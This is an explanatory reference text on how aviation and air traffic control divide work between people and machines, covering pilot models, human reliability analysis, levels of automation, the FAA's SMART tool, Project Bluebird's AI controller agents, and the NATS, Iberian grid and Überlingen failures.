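Dividing by jω weakens the response as the frequency rises. The response is larger than the error below ωc and smaller above it, so the pilot and machine correct slow disturbances well but do little about fast ones. The division also delays every wave by a quarter of a cycle. The factor e^(−jωτ) delays the response by a further τ seconds without changing its size.

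The formula also limits how strongly a pilot can respond when tracking the marker. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains that a strong response corrects errors quickly, but the response must be smaller than the error at the frequency where it lags by half a cycle, because a correction that late pushes the wrong way. Dividing by jω already adds a lag of a quarter of a cycle, so the delay τ must add less than another quarter, or π/2 radians, at the crossover frequency ωc. The loop is therefore stable only if ωc · τ is less than π/2.

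McRuer and Krendel illustrate the model with recordings of people controlling different simulated machines. The table's top row comes from a relatively untrained subject, and the other two rows come from a professional instructor pilot.

| What the stick controlled | What the person responded to | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's position | The error accumulated over time | 0.18 s |
| The marker's speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
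| The marker's acceleration | How fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |

The subjects adapted to each machine so that the product of their transfer function and the machine's kept the same form. When the stick controls speed, the machine accumulates the pilot's movements over time, so she can respond in proportion to the error. When the stick controls acceleration, the machine accumulates them twice, and she has to cancel one accumulation by anticipating where the error is heading, which makes her slower. With a delay of 0.14 seconds, the loop stays stable up to a crossover frequency of about 11 radians per second, but with 0.43 seconds the limit falls to about 3.7. Before anyone builds an aircraft, an engineer can therefore conclude that it will be easier to fly precisely if its controls behave like those in the middle row. McRuer and Krendel read the delays off the traces by eye, so the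 figures are only illustrative.

The model describes only a practised person who gives her full attention to one unpredictable signal. The engineering software company MathWorks, which supplies the model as a ready-made block for simulations, warns that it is valid only around the crossover frequency and not for sudden steps in the signal. Some of the pilot's movement never fits the formula. McRuer and Krendel call this part the remnant and treat it as noise that she adds.

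Automation has also taken over much of the work that the model describes. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) identifies four nested control loops in aviation. The autopilot holds values such as speed and heading, responding in about half a second. Guidance works over about fifteen seconds, navigation over a minute and air traffic management over ten minutes. As machines took over the faster loops, the pilot's job changed from controlling the aircraft's path to managing the systems that control it. Engineers still need the older kind of model for hand flying. *Virtual Pilot Models* (2023), for example, treats the human operator as the controller that closes the aircraft's control loop. But the formula doesn't apply to an air traffic controller deciding which of two arrivals should go first, because she isn't tracking a marker.

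### The probability of a mistake

For tasks like hers, engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people get a task wrong. According to HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, all such methods share the principles that any task has some chance of failure even under the best achievable conditions, and that worse conditions raise that chance.

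The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, puts both principles into one formula:

HEP = G × [(E₁ − 1) · P₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) · P₂ + 1] × ...

HEP is the human error probability. G is the basic probability for the type of task, which the analyst looks up in a table. Each E is the maximum factor by which an "error-producing condition", such as unfamiliarity or a shortage of time, can multiply the probability. Each P is the analyst's judgement, between 0 and 1, of how fully that condition applies. As P goes from 0 to 1, the bracket rises from 1, which leaves the probability unchanged, to E.

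Suppose an analyst wants the probability that the controller overlooks a conflict when she checks the climb request that opened this reference. He classes the check as a familiar, highly practised routine task that occurs several times an hour, for which G is 0.0004. The sector is busy, so he judges that shortage of time, which in HEART can multiply errors by up to 11, applies at 0.4 of its full strength. The route layout is slightly unfamiliar to the controller, so he also includes unfamiliarity, which can multiply errors by up to 17, and puts its strength at 0.1.

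- Shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- Unfamiliarity: (17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2.6
- HEP = 0.0004 × 5 × 2.6 = 0.0052, or about 1 in 190

This result is less precise than it looks because it depends heavily on how the analyst classified the task. Checking a climb in a busy sector is routine for a controller, but it could also fit what HEART calls a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill. HPOG lists that category at 0.16, which is 400 times the figure he used. With the same two conditions, the formula would then give 2.08, which is impossible for a probability, and analysts cap such results at 1. An analyst could tell from the impossible result that the classification was bad, but a less extreme choice could be just as wrong without anyone noticing.

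Comparisons between HEART estimates are more reliable than the estimates themselves. In this example, relieving the time pressure divides the estimate by 5 whether G is 0.0004 or 0.003. Even if nobody should believe the 1 in 190 figure, an employer could reasonably use HEART to decide whether to spend money on staffing or on familiarisation training.

### When two safeguards miss the same conflict

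Designers usually want to know how often all the safeguards fail together. Suppose that conflict alert misses 1 conflict in 100, and that a controller, scanning the display on her own, misses 1 in 1,000. (The figures are invented.) If the two fail independently, both miss

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 conflict in 100,000.

Now suppose that among the conflicts for which the alert stays silent, the controller misses 1 in 10. Then both miss

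0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 conflict in 1,000,

which is a hundred times more. The difference is easier to see in counts. The table follows 100,000 conflicts and keeps the controller's overall record the same in both cases.

| | Independent failures | Linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts the alert misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of those, conflicts the controller also misses | 1 | 100 |
| Conflicts she misses that the alert catches | 99 | 0 |
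| Conflicts she misses in all | 100 | 100 |

The separate failure rates of the software and the controller do not determine how well the two work together. Testing each one separately would give identical results in both cases, but the alert reduces undetected conflicts from 100 to 1 in the left-hand column and prevents none in the right-hand column.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the conflicts the software misses are no harder than average for the controller to catch, but they may be harder. A transponder that transmits a false altitude gives both the software and the controller the wrong information. An aircraft that turns unexpectedly may make both of their projections wrong. A controller who has learned that the alert nearly always sounds may also scan less carefully, as experiments on people monitoring automation give some reason to expect. In that case, the controller's rate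 of 1 in 1,000 is out of date if it was measured before the alert was introduced.

Some methods of reliability analysis correct for the way one failure can make another more likely. In Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's handbook for American nuclear power plants, the analyst rates how strongly one human action depends on the one before it. If the dependence is rated "low", an error probability of p becomes (1 + 19p)/20 after an earlier failure, so 1 in 1,000 becomes roughly 1 in 20. The formula is a convention, but it shows that even low dependence can remove most of the benefit of a backup. A designer who relies on a human controller to catch the machine's errors therefore has to explain why the controller would catch the cases the machine missed.

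### Levels of automation

Fitts and colleagues asked whether a person or a machine should do a job. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued in 2000 that this question was too coarse, since most jobs have several stages and a designer can automate each to a different degree. The stages they distinguished were acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

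For decisions, they used a ten-point scale Sheridan developed with William Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at 3 it narrows them down, and at 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 it acts by itself. It always tells the person afterwards at 7, only if asked at 8, and only if it decides to at 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

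The two warning systems in air traffic control show why the stages need separate treatment.

| Stage | Conflict alert | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Automatic | Automatic |
| Analyse it | Automatic | Automatic |
| Decide | Controller | Device gives one instruction, to climb or descend |
| Act | Controller, by radio | Pilot, by flying the manoeuvre |

Conflict alert and TCAS both automate the first two stages almost completely. In the third, conflict alert leaves the controller to find a solution, while TCAS provides one. Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to choose a level of automation for each stage by its likely effects on the person, such as changes in workload, situational awareness and skill loss. Designers should then check how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Parasuraman and colleagues were most cautious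 about high levels of decision automation where the risks are high.

The scale ranks what the computer does and leaves out the rules the person must follow, so it can misrepresent how much freedom the person has. International rules tell pilots to follow a TCAS instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, which leaves them much less freedom than someone who gets a suggestion from a route planner. Yet the scale would seem to put both systems at level 4, because TCAS only announces the instruction.

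### What automation leaves behind

The most influential criticism of this way of dividing work is "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Hollnagel (2023) summarises its argument in *Human factors in control*. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, but designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. And a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves her the tasks he couldn't work out how to automate.

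Those tasks are likely to be hard. If software issued every routine clearance and passed on only the conflicts it couldn't solve, the controller would receive the day's most difficult problems without having handled the traffic that led up to them, and she would be out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation might require the greatest investment in training operators, because they so rarely need to step in. De Winter and Dodou point out that Fitts and colleagues anticipated much of this in 1951, when they warned that a pilot who relied on the autopilot might lose his skill in flying by hand.

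Bainbridge's argument also affects the numbers in a reliability analysis. The figure of 0.0004 in the HEART example applied because the controller did the check several times an hour. If nearly all the checks are automated, the few she still does no longer belong in the category for tasks done that often. An analyst who keeps the old figure for the new design assumes that the controller has stayed the same even though her job has changed. Critics call this assumption the "substitution myth". Sidney Dekker and David Woods, whom de Winter and Dodou quote at length, argue that exploiting a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody anticipated, rather than simply removing a human weakness. They recommend that designers ask how to make automation a good team player instead of asking who does what.

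Nehemiah Jordan made an older objection in 1963, when he wrote that the more comparable a person becomes to a machine, the less anyone needs the person. To compare the two at some function, an engineer has to specify the function exactly, and an exact specification is most of what he needs to build the machine. Fitts himself had noticed the problem in 1962. He thought he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list at all, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

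De Winter and Dodou defend the list against both its author and its critics. They treat it as a theory of how engineers divide work rather than as instructions, and they find the theory simple and broadly correct, since machines have mostly taken over the routine tasks. They answer Jordan by noting that judgement, improvisation and induction are in the human column because nobody could describe them mechanically. This is a fair reading of the report, but it makes the human column a record of what engineers had not yet specified, which is close to what Bainbridge complained of. It also means that the column's contents depend on when the list is written. De Winter and Dodou acknowledged in 2011 that computers already beat people at some tasks of perception and reasoning, and machine learning has gone much further since.

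Their other, stronger reply is that theories of teamwork between people and machines give designers a broad view of what to consider, but don't help them decide whether to automate a particular function, and are hard to test. Gavan Lintern, whom they cite, argues that nobody who wants to work with engineers can abandon function allocation. Someone must eventually decide whether the software or the controller issues a clearance. The critics haven't shown that the designer can avoid this decision, only that he should make it by considering the whole job it would leave the controller.

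### The joint system and the cockpit that remembers

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed that engineers model a person and a machine together as a "joint cognitive system", rather than as two parts that exchange inputs and outputs. They judge the system by how well the whole keeps control of what it is doing. A crew and its cockpit automation form one such system, which is part of a larger one that includes air traffic management.

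Hollnagel's boundary must include whatever matters to the system's ability to keep control and can be effectively controlled by the system. Weather matters to a flight, but nobody can control it, so it stays outside. This boundary often agrees with the one drawn by the Delft rule, which was based on what the function needs and what people can design, but Hollnagel's can move during a work shift as the things under control change. He also recommends giving people and machines overlapping functions so that they can redistribute the work when conditions change. The Tavistock researchers similarly favoured redundancy of functions among workers.

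Hollnagel's example from Langen, near Frankfurt, shows what this approach can reveal about how controllers talk. A standard instruction to an arriving flight takes 4.7 seconds to say, but a controller there shortened it to 3.0 seconds by opening with "Gude", a local greeting, and dropping several of the prescribed words. Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, so 50 arrivals an hour need about 700, not counting the pilots' replies. If every transmission took as long as the one in the example, the short form would fill about 35 minutes of each hour, while the standard wording would fill about 55 and leave pilots hardly any time to repeat their instructions.

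A reliability analyst might record the missing words as errors, but Hollnagel thinks such adjustments are why everyday work succeeds. He thinks they are also why it sometimes goes wrong, since people make them with limited time and information. His example shows that the shortcut saves time but gives no figures for how often a pilot mishears it, so it supports the first half of his claim better than the second. A manager would need to know both the time saved and the rate of mishearing to decide whether to forbid the shortcut.

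Edwin Hutchins, an American cognitive scientist, went further in redefining the unit of analysis. In his 1995 paper "How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds", he asked how an airline crew keeps track of the speeds it needs while slowing down to land. The safe speeds depend on the aircraft's weight and on the position of the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that let a wing fly slowly. The crew works out the weight, finds the printed card for that weight, and props it up where both pilots can see it. They then set small markers, called speed bugs, at those speeds around the rim of each airspeed dial. During the approach, one pilot looks at where the needle is relative to the next marker, without having to recall a number or compare two numbers, and the other pilot checks and calls out deviations.

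Hutchins concluded that the memory for speeds belongs to the cockpit as a whole. Testing the pilots' recall in a laboratory would reveal little about how reliably the crew flies at the right speed, because the crew relies heavily on the card and the dial's markers. Designers can learn from this approach, known as distributed cognition, that a new display may add mental work even when it contains the same information. If a digital number replaces the dial and its markers, for example, each pilot has to read and compare figures. But the approach doesn't provide a probability or a rule for choosing between two designs, and an engineer who needs those must go back to the methods that Hutchins's work calls into question.

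### Judgement, improvisation and refusal

Suppose an air traffic controller tells her supervisor that she won't accept any more aircraft into her sector because she thinks the traffic is becoming unsafe. Engineers' models differ in how much of this refusal, and the judgement behind it, they can represent.

The 1951 lists include judgement and improvisation but not refusal. Fitts and colleagues described judgement as drawing on past experience that is similar, but not identical, to the present situation. That gives a designer a reason to keep an experienced person in the sector, but no way to predict what she will decide. In the report's foreword, Morris Viteles passed on a reviewer's warning that a person's output "is not always simply a function of input" and that human engineering should not rely only on a machine model of behaviour.

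The crossover model does not represent the controller's decision or similar decisions by a pilot. It describes a pilot who is trying to reduce the error on the display. If she judges the approach unsafe and abandons the landing, she has changed the goal, and the formula for following the original path no longer describes her. Smaller improvisations are counted in the remnant, along with the tremor of her hand.

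In HEART, whether an action counts as a failure depends on how the analyst defines the task. The controller's refusal of an aircraft from the neighbouring sector counts as a failure if her task is to accept each one offered, but may count as a success if her task is to keep aircraft apart. The method covers only how she might get a prescribed task wrong, not how she might invent a solution that no procedure contains. An analysis that uses HEART alone will therefore understate what a design loses when it removes her.

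On the levels of automation scale, a controller can refuse an action at level 5, where the computer waits for her approval, and at level 6, where it acts unless she vetoes in time. But she can refuse only what the computer proposes, and the scale doesn't cover an objection to the amount of traffic. At level 6, a controller who was too busy to read the proposal also looks the same in the record as one who considered it and agreed.

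Hollnagel and Woods can describe the controller's refusal as an attempt to keep control, and their approach accounts for improvisation better than any of the older models. But an act that keeps control at one level of the system may reduce it at another. The controller keeps control of her sector, but the traffic manager upstream now has to hold the aircraft she won't take and may lose some control of his. The approach shows this conflict but doesn't settle whose goal should come first, because that is a question about authority.

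Hutchins's method could trace how the controller's doubt arose from the display and the conversation around her, and whether she had any way to report it to someone who could act on it. The method is less suited to judging whether she was right to refuse, because that requires asking the controller for her reasons, and a display doesn't have reasons.

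## How airspace management divides work between people and machines

Suppose an airline plans an evening flight from Chicago O'Hare to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, and forecasters expect thunderstorms on the way. Several people will make decisions about the flight before it lands, most of them without speaking to one another. Software will do part of the work for each of them. The table follows the flight through American airspace, with typical times.

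| Stage | What software computes | What a person decides | Time available | Who can override whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing the plan | Route, fuel and flying time, from forecast winds | The airline's dispatcher picks a route and the captain agrees to it | Hours | Either can refuse to let the flight go |
| Fitting it into the traffic | Expected demand and capacity; a departure time for each flight | A traffic manager decides whether to delay or reroute flights | Half an hour to several hours | The departure time binds the airline and the tower; the captain can still refuse a route as unsafe |
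| Take-off | Warnings of a possible collision on the runway | A tower controller fits the departure between arrivals | Seconds to a minute or two | The controller can cancel the clearance; the captain can refuse it, or stop while enough runway remains |
| Cruise | Projected paths, and possible conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead | A controller chooses which aircraft turns, climbs or descends | Minutes | Pilots normally comply, but can say they are unable to, or deviate in an emergency |
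| Imminent collision | A TCAS instruction to climb or descend | The pilots fly the manoeuvre | About 5 seconds to start responding | TCAS takes precedence over the controller; pilots may disregard it only if following it would endanger the aircraft |
| Arrival | A time for each aircraft to cross a point near the airport | A controller decides how each aircraft will gain or lose the minutes | About 20 minutes | The controller can depart from the schedule for safety; a traffic manager can revise it |
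| Landing | Guidance to the runway; warnings of low altitude | A tower controller clears the landing and the pilots decide whether to continue | Seconds | Either can break off the landing |

Passengers see the traffic manager's work only as a delay. Suppose storms cut National's capacity to 24 landings an hour for two hours, and airlines have scheduled 34 in each, which is twenty more flights than the airport can take. Software can spread the delay by giving each flight a later departure time, so that aircraft wait at the gate instead of circling. The traffic manager decides whether to do this, and for how long, using a forecast that may be wrong. If he delays dozens of flights and the storms miss the airport, the delays were unnecessary. If he does nothing and the storms arrive, controllers near Washington get twenty more aircraft than they have room for.

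The less time people have, the less freedom they have to disagree with the software. The traffic manager has hours and can reject any proposal, while a pilot has about five seconds to start following a TCAS instruction, too little time to evaluate it properly. The phrase "a human decides" therefore covers very different situations within one flight.

### SMART and who decides

The newest American tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is for traffic managers. In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, awarded a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million to Air Space Intelligence, a software company in Boston. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, the contract covers both SMART and the larger system it runs in, which will replace the FAA's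 ageing software for managing traffic flow. News reports often give the full sum as the price of SMART alone.

SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends different routes or departure times before aircraft leave. For the Chicago flight, it might suggest flying south of the storms, which adds ten minutes, instead of waiting an hour at the gate. *Flying* reported before the launch that the FAA would focus on airspace from 24,000 feet up, and that officials envisioned forecasts up to six months ahead. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, complained in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that none of the agency's facilities can see the whole national airspace in one picture, which the FAA's *SMART One Pager* says the tool will create.

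The FAA started using SMART on 21 September 2026 for three Washington-area airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. It had planned a 90-day evaluation before going further. Six days before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had promised that AI would be "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). On 10 November, 50 days into the evaluation, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic, despite concerns in Congress about testing and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

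"The machine never makes a decision," Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that makes SMART, told NPR in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. He said the software does the computation and a traffic manager decides whether to accept its recommendation. That would put SMART in the lower half of the levels of automation scale, where the computer suggests and a person acts.

Accounts of the system differ on who decides whether to follow its recommendations. According to an FAA statement in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, agency staff review every recommendation, and the leaders of local facilities accept or decline it. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, cites the New York Times in describing how officials at the FAA's national Command Center in Virginia send recommendations to controllers,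 who can heed or ignore them. These accounts may describe different steps. The difference matters because if a facility's leader accepts a reroute and the controller receives it as an ordinary change of plan, the controller hasn't made the decision, even though a human has.

In an October letter, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA whether controllers and traffic managers could override a recommendation after local leaders had accepted it, and whether anyone would record the override (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The lawmakers had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch a few days ahead or not at all. They also cited research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, and argued that overworked people are especially prone to it. April McClain Delaney,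 one of the letter's leaders, asked the FAA to explain "who is accountable when something goes wrong", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

Airlines' comments on SMART have been mixed. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* quotes the heads of several large carriers supporting it, while the lawmakers quote airline officials who thought the tool was not yet ready to transform flight operations. Dave Riley, a former FAA controller, told NPR that SMART was a step in the right direction but wouldn't end the staffing shortage, which forces many controllers to work mandatory overtime.

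Bedford defended the expansion at a House hearing on 1 December. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he said that airlines and others had asked to test the tool on more routes, and that it runs separately from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart. He described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert, and said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route around it. When a congressman asked which benchmarks would show SMART was ready to expand, Bedford mentioned a safety officer and the separation from controllers' systems, but named no specific benchmark.

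Keeping SMART separate protects against the worst kind of failure, in which software sends two aircraft to the same place, but it does less to prevent excessive workload. Every flight that avoids a storm passes through another controller's sector, and a bad forecast could put more aircraft there than that controller can safely handle. The 19 diversions are an example of what SMART might have done. To measure its actual performance, the FAA would have to compare its predictions with the traffic that turned up and examine what happened when managers rejected its advice. The FAA would also have to set a standard beforehand, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether SMART had passed, even if the results were good.

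### Software takes the trainee's exam

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the sector controller's job as still manual: existing tools predict paths and point out conflicts, but don't suggest how to resolve them. The work is part of Project Bluebird, in which NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, is developing software agents with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

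Earlier researchers had mostly tested such agents on simplified problems they had devised themselves, but Carvell and colleagues used the exam that NATS gives its trainees. New controllers take a five-month basic course that includes about 30 practice exercises in a simulator, set in an invented sector called Medway. The researchers rebuilt these exercises in their own simulator and let the agents practise on them, but held back the final test exercises. In each assessment, an agent controlled traffic for three 30-minute runs, and an instructor watched, graded and wrote a report on each run. A certified assessor then read the three reports and marked each area of competence satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A pass requires a satisfactory mark in every area.

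Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with controllers. Falcon plans a route and heights for each aircraft, then keeps adjusting the plans in search of a safe and efficient combination. Neither learned its methods from recordings of past traffic.

According to Carvell and colleagues, the assessor gave these marks:

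| Agent and date of exam | Areas marked satisfactory | Areas marked unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination with other sectors | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed on safety, even though the assessors recorded no loss of separation, because the course also requires a controller to give instructions that would remain safe if she could give no more. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb from 30,000 to 34,000 feet, and another will cross its path at 32,000. A controller could clear the whole climb because she calculates that the first aircraft will be well above the second when they cross. If it climbs too slowly and the radio fails, they may collide. Or she could clear it to 31,000 feet, wait until the other has passed, and then clear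 the rest. Either way the aircraft may end up miles apart, so a program that counted only losses of separation would score the two methods equally, but an instructor would fail the first. In comments on Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation in this sense.

The grades seem fairly dependable. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs completed by human trainees or agents. Their agreement was 0.64, where 1 means they all ranked the runs identically, and they were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people. Hawk's improvement deserves more caution, because its developers had revised it after reading detailed comments on the first exam, and three half-hour runs can't show how it would perform in a different sector or on an unusual day.

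Controllers who watched the agents at work also found faults that weren't dangerous. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), the display marked which other aircraft each agent was taking into account. One group saw that the agent Hawk was taking into account an aircraft that was catching up with another at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They also couldn't understand why Hawk kept steering another flight that could have gone back to its own navigation. The display helped them see what the agent was doing, but this sometimes made them trust it less. One controller said that repeated failures to plan early built up an "increasing amount of negativity towards it".

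### A quarter more traffic

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tried using software as a partner for the human controller. Its Digital Interactive Reliable Controller carries out some tasks by itself and agrees with the human on who does what. According to DLR, such teams handled up to 25 percent more traffic. *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the figure comes from simulations and is measured against the maximum workload currently defined for a sector.

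Authorities set that maximum as a planning limit that leaves controllers some spare capacity. A controller working alone in the same simulator might also exceed it for a while, and the comparison doesn't show by how much. "Up to" also means that 25 percent was the best result, which may not be typical. So the trial is some evidence that sharing work with software raises capacity, but it doesn't measure how much the software adds.

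Suppose a digital controller lets a sector with a limit of 16 aircraft take a quarter more, or 20. If the software fails when the sector is full, the human controller has to manage all 20, four above the original limit, including some that the software was handling. An airspace authority could prepare for this by making sure she can always hand off or hold the extra aircraft in time, but it would then have to give up some of the added capacity.

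### What job descriptions leave out

Rob Procter and Mark Rouncefield, two sociologists of work attached to Project Bluebird, studied how controllers work now. For *Trustworthy AI* (2025), they observed two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held discussions of about an hour each with 12 controllers. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), their follow-up, looked more closely at trust between colleagues.

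British controllers work in "watches", groups that share a shift pattern and come to know one another well. To hand an aircraft to the next sector, two controllers formally need only agree on a heading and a height. How a controller does this depends on who is working the next sector, even among equally qualified colleagues, and no job description would tell her to make that distinction. With an experienced colleague whose style she knows, she may leave some agreements unspoken and use shortcuts that get aircraft through faster and save fuel. With somebody who qualified recently, she spells out her intentions and keeps to a more formal style. She also monitors how busy her neighbours are, so that she can make requests when they have time to deal with them.

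Controllers need similar knowledge of their tools. One recalled conflict-detection software that flagged many possible conflicts for a single climb. "At least half" were never conflicts, so controllers had to "get good at weeding out" the spurious ones. Another thought a tool was right about 90 percent of the time, and had learned where to be careful by getting caught out. These are impressions, perhaps of different tools, and shouldn't be read as error rates. Controllers also swap tips about such weaknesses, and different watches may use the same equipment differently.

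Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool doesn't have to be perfectly reliable to be useful, provided that controllers can recognise when not to rely on it. This is plausible, but when developers update an AI tool often, what a controller has learned about one version may be wrong about the next, and she may find that out during a busy shift.

The studies don't establish that the informal methods are safer than the formal ones. They record what controllers do and how they explain it, and controllers have every reason to think well of their own work. An unspoken agreement can also fail if one controller wrongly believes the other has understood. But a designer who replaced one of the two controllers with an agent would remove the shortcuts along with that risk, and would then have to find out how useful the shortcuts had been.

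### The flight plan that stopped the software

People are also supposed to keep air traffic moving when the machines fail. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software NATS uses to process flight plans automatically for UK airspace failed. The Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, set up an independent review, which published its final report in November 2024.

A valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, crossing the UK, triggered the failure. Flight plans describe a route as a series of named points, and some points share a name. "DVL" stands for both Deauville in Normandy and Devils Lake in North Dakota, and this flight would pass both. The software had to work out which part of the route lay in UK airspace. It couldn't find the exit point in the airline's original plan, so it searched that plan for the next point, Deauville, but found Devils Lake, thousands of miles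 earlier on the route. The flight therefore appeared to leave the UK before entering it. The programmers hadn't provided for this, and the software shut itself down to avoid passing wrong data to controllers.

A backup computer took over at once, but it ran the same software, received the same plan, and shut down too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. An identical backup protects well against a broken disk but not against a plan that the software can't process. The two shutdowns are an extreme case of linked failures, such as a controller and a conflict alert missing the same aircraft.

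After the software stopped processing flight plans, aircraft at first flew as usual because controllers still had radar, radio and about four hours of stored flight data. Staff began entering new plans by hand, but they could process only about 60 an hour, compared with several hundred for the software. NATS therefore restricted the number of flights, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

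Repairing the software also depended on people and where they were. The engineer on call was at home and couldn't do the necessary restart remotely, so he had to spend about an hour and a half travelling to the site. NATS didn't call the software's manufacturer, which had the knowledge to find the cause, until more than four hours after the failure.

The manual fallback did protect safety, because air traffic control can safely handle less traffic by keeping aircraft on the ground. The FAA did this on 13 November 2026, when it stopped departures across the United States after a communications failure at its high-altitude centres. According to sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused a reboot and a crash. By 8 p.m. Eastern time that day, airlines had cancelled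 5,000 flights and delayed more than 10,000, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The failure came three days after SMART's national expansion, which led to speculation about a link. Air Space Intelligence denied that its products or their integration with the FAA had any part in the failure, and the account from CBS's sources doesn't involve them.

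### Seconds and minutes on the Iberian grid

Flights can be held on the ground, but an electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment and keep voltage within limits. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 pm. The Spanish government and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated and reconstructed what happened.

In the half hour before the collapse, human operators saw power and voltage swinging across the grid, and calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and changing the flow of electricity to France. These measures also tended to raise the voltage. The operators looked for a conventional power station to help control it, but the quickest would have needed about an hour and a half to start.

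Automatic protection equipment then took over. It disconnects a generator when the voltage passes a set limit, to prevent damage. Some of the generators that disconnected had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. The Spanish inquiry found that some had done so before the voltage reached the permitted limit. The grid collapsed about half a minute after the first large loss of generation, too quickly for an operator to diagnose the problem or telephone a power station. People had to restart the grid piece by piece afterwards, and Spain's transmission network wasn't fully restored until early the next morning.

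In the UK, four hours of stored data and the option of holding flights gave people time to act as a slow fallback. In Spain and Portugal, grid operators could not have stopped the final cascade. Their chance to prevent it came earlier and depended on what they could see and which power stations were running.

### Where the component description fits

Describing people as components is useful when a task's inputs, required outputs and speed can be specified, as they can for entering flight plans. The human backup could enter 60 plans an hour. Anyone who had compared that rate with the normal traffic and the four-hour store could have predicted roughly when NATS would have to restrict flights. The same kind of comparison shows that a grid needs automatic voltage control for events that last seconds. Describing operators this way does not demean them, and they are worse off when a designer ignores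 their limits and gives them a task that nobody could do.

The sector controller's job is harder to specify, and Project Bluebird made a serious attempt, holding 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide what the agents should have to do. The project left out radio communication, human factors, and resolving conflicts by talking to neighbouring sectors, and it fixed the terms of each handover in advance. These simplifications are reasonable for a first test of whether software can control traffic, but they exclude much of what Procter and Rouncefield saw in the operations rooms. An agent that earned four satisfactory marks would have shown that it could do the specified tasks, and someone would still have to do the rest.

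Procter and Rouncefield mention that the agent could either recommend actions to a controller or control the sector while she supervises and steps in. The apparent safety of the second arrangement depends on the supervisor being able to replace the agent, and UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their qualification for a sector. If the agent does the controlling, an employer who wants the supervisor as a fallback will have to switch it off regularly so that she can practise.

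## The Überlingen collision: a person given a part that conflicted with a machine

At 21:35:32 UTC (23:35:32 local time) on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided at 34,890 feet, just north of Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. The Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona and the Boeing from Bergamo to Brussels. All 71 people on the two aircraft died: the Boeing's two pilots, and the Tupolev's nine crew members and 60 passengers, most of them children. In the last minute, a controller in Zurich had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, while the aircraft's collision avoidance system, TCAS, had issued an instruction to climb.

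The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau. German law limits such investigations to preventing future accidents, so the report identifies causes but does not assign blame or liability.

### One controller, two workstations

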